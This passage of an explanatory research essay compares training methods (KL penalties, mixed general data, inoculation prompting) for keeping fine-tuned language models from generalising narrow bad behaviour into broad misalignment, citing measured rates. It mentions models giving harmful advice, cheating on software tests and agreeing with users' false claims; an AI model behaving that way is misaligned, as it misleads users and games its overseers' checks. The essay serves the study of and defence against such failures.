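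These experiments mostly keep the training objective fixed and change the data. They show that the data strongly influence which solution ordinary fine-tuning reaches, but they don't show that a different objective would lead to the same solution.

### Making the training procedure decide

The KL experiment is the best evidence that the training procedure can determine which solution is chosen, because training on the same bad medical advice with a different objective produced a different solution. But the KL penalty also added information that the medical data lacked about how the original model answers questions on other subjects. Any deliberate tie-breaking rule needs some information of this kind, because the training examples alone don't show which generalisation people want.

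Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared several such rules in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The table gives averages over the four datasets, with one run for each.

| Method | Extra information needed | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the training domain |
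|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty on the training data | the original model | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| 5% general examples, chosen at random | ordinary questions with good answers | 2.2% | 35.5% |
| 5% general examples, selected | the same, plus models that are already misaligned | 1.0% | 36.3% |
| Prompt that requests evil behaviour | a description of the unwanted behaviour | 11.5% | 34.6% |

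The last column should stay high, because the aim was to let a model learn its narrow task without the behaviour spreading. The narrow task here is harmful, but a company that offers fine-tuning would want the same for harmless tasks.

**KL penalties.** The penalty in this comparison lowered the values in both columns. Kaczér and colleagues, unlike Soligo and colleagues, computed it on the fine-tuning data, so it also discouraged the narrow behaviour. The penalty takes little extra computation, but it can stop a model from learning an unusual task. In an arithmetic exercise where symbols such as + and × swapped meanings, models reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0% or 1% with the penalty. The penalty did not lower the score on questions in Faroese, which was 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. A penalty computed only on other subjects should interfere less with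 the task, but it requires suitable examples from those subjects.

**General examples.** Mixing in ordinary questions with good answers increases the amount of training in proportion to the number of examples added. The selected examples were those that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did. For each example, Kaczér and colleagues calculated approximately

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / loss of the aligned model.

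An example with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores 0.5. Adding high-scoring examples to the training set raises the loss of the general solution, which removes its advantage over the narrow one. The misaligned models used to select examples had not been trained on the new fine-tuning data. The method worked on insecure code even when these models came only from the legal, medical and security domains.

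It is unclear why a small amount of general data worked so well here when Soligo and colleagues had to dilute their medical data until the model hardly learned the task. The two groups used different models and different additional examples. The test in the table is also small, with eight questions in three formats. It doesn't count incoherent answers as misaligned, so a method that damages the model could look safe. But incoherent answers also fell with the selected examples, from 18.1% to 13.4%, so such damage doesn't explain their success.

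More varied training examples can change which solution the algorithm chooses. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In those levels, running to the end no longer earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so the training data distinguished the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This method requires no change to the optimiser, but the designer has to know which features to separate and be able to produce examples that separate them.

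The designer may not know this in advance, as in the speech experiment. When Ginjala and colleagues increased the training set from 460 to 960 hours and included more varied recordings, the seed had less influence on most of their measures of fairness between groups of speakers. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37, and training for three passes instead of one increased it by a factor of 1.20 on their main measure. A direct comparison of variety and quantity was inconclusive.

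Unlabelled experience may be easier to obtain. The second agent in *CoinRun* kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and it turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. An agent can learn from such experience that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the designer wanted, so the learning method still has to supply a preference.

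**Changed training prompts.** *Inoculation Prompting* describes training a model with an added instruction that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. With the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. Training probably changed the model's default language less because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program applied the same idea to models that learn to cheat on software tests.

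Inoculation prompting requires almost no extra computation, but tests of it have a confound. A model may learn to show a behaviour only when the training prompt is present. If the test omits that prompt, any fixed prompt used in training can appear to suppress the behaviour, even if its content is irrelevant. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) reports signs of this in several experiments. Some irrelevant prompts reduced emergent misalignment, and prompts aimed at one unwanted trait often suppressed a wanted trait as well.

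Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which makes it harder for the model to tie its behaviour to one piece of text. The wanted traits often returned, but so did some of the unwanted ones. They conclude that the confound accounts for part of the method's apparent success, but can't determine how much.

A comparison with placebo prompts suggests there is also a real effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong prompts requesting the unwanted trait reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models. They worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the test included the training prompt.

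The suppressed behaviour can still return. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that this is more likely when a new prompt produces activations similar to those during training, even if its wording is different. Suppressing a behaviour may also not be enough. A model that agrees with users' false claims should learn to correct them, but *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that the method rarely taught models to do so.

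All these methods add information, whether as examples, a reference model or an instruction, so one could still argue that the data decide which solution is chosen. But the way training uses the information also matters. Soligo and colleagues used examples from other subjects in both of their attempts to obtain a narrow solution. Mixing good advice into the training set produced a model that gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, while training with the KL penalty produced bad medical advice up to 65% of the time. There were no misaligned answers to the general questions in either case.

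The procedure's effect may not last, however. The narrow models became generally misaligned again when training continued without the penalty, and later fine-tuning on similar medical data would probably have the same result.
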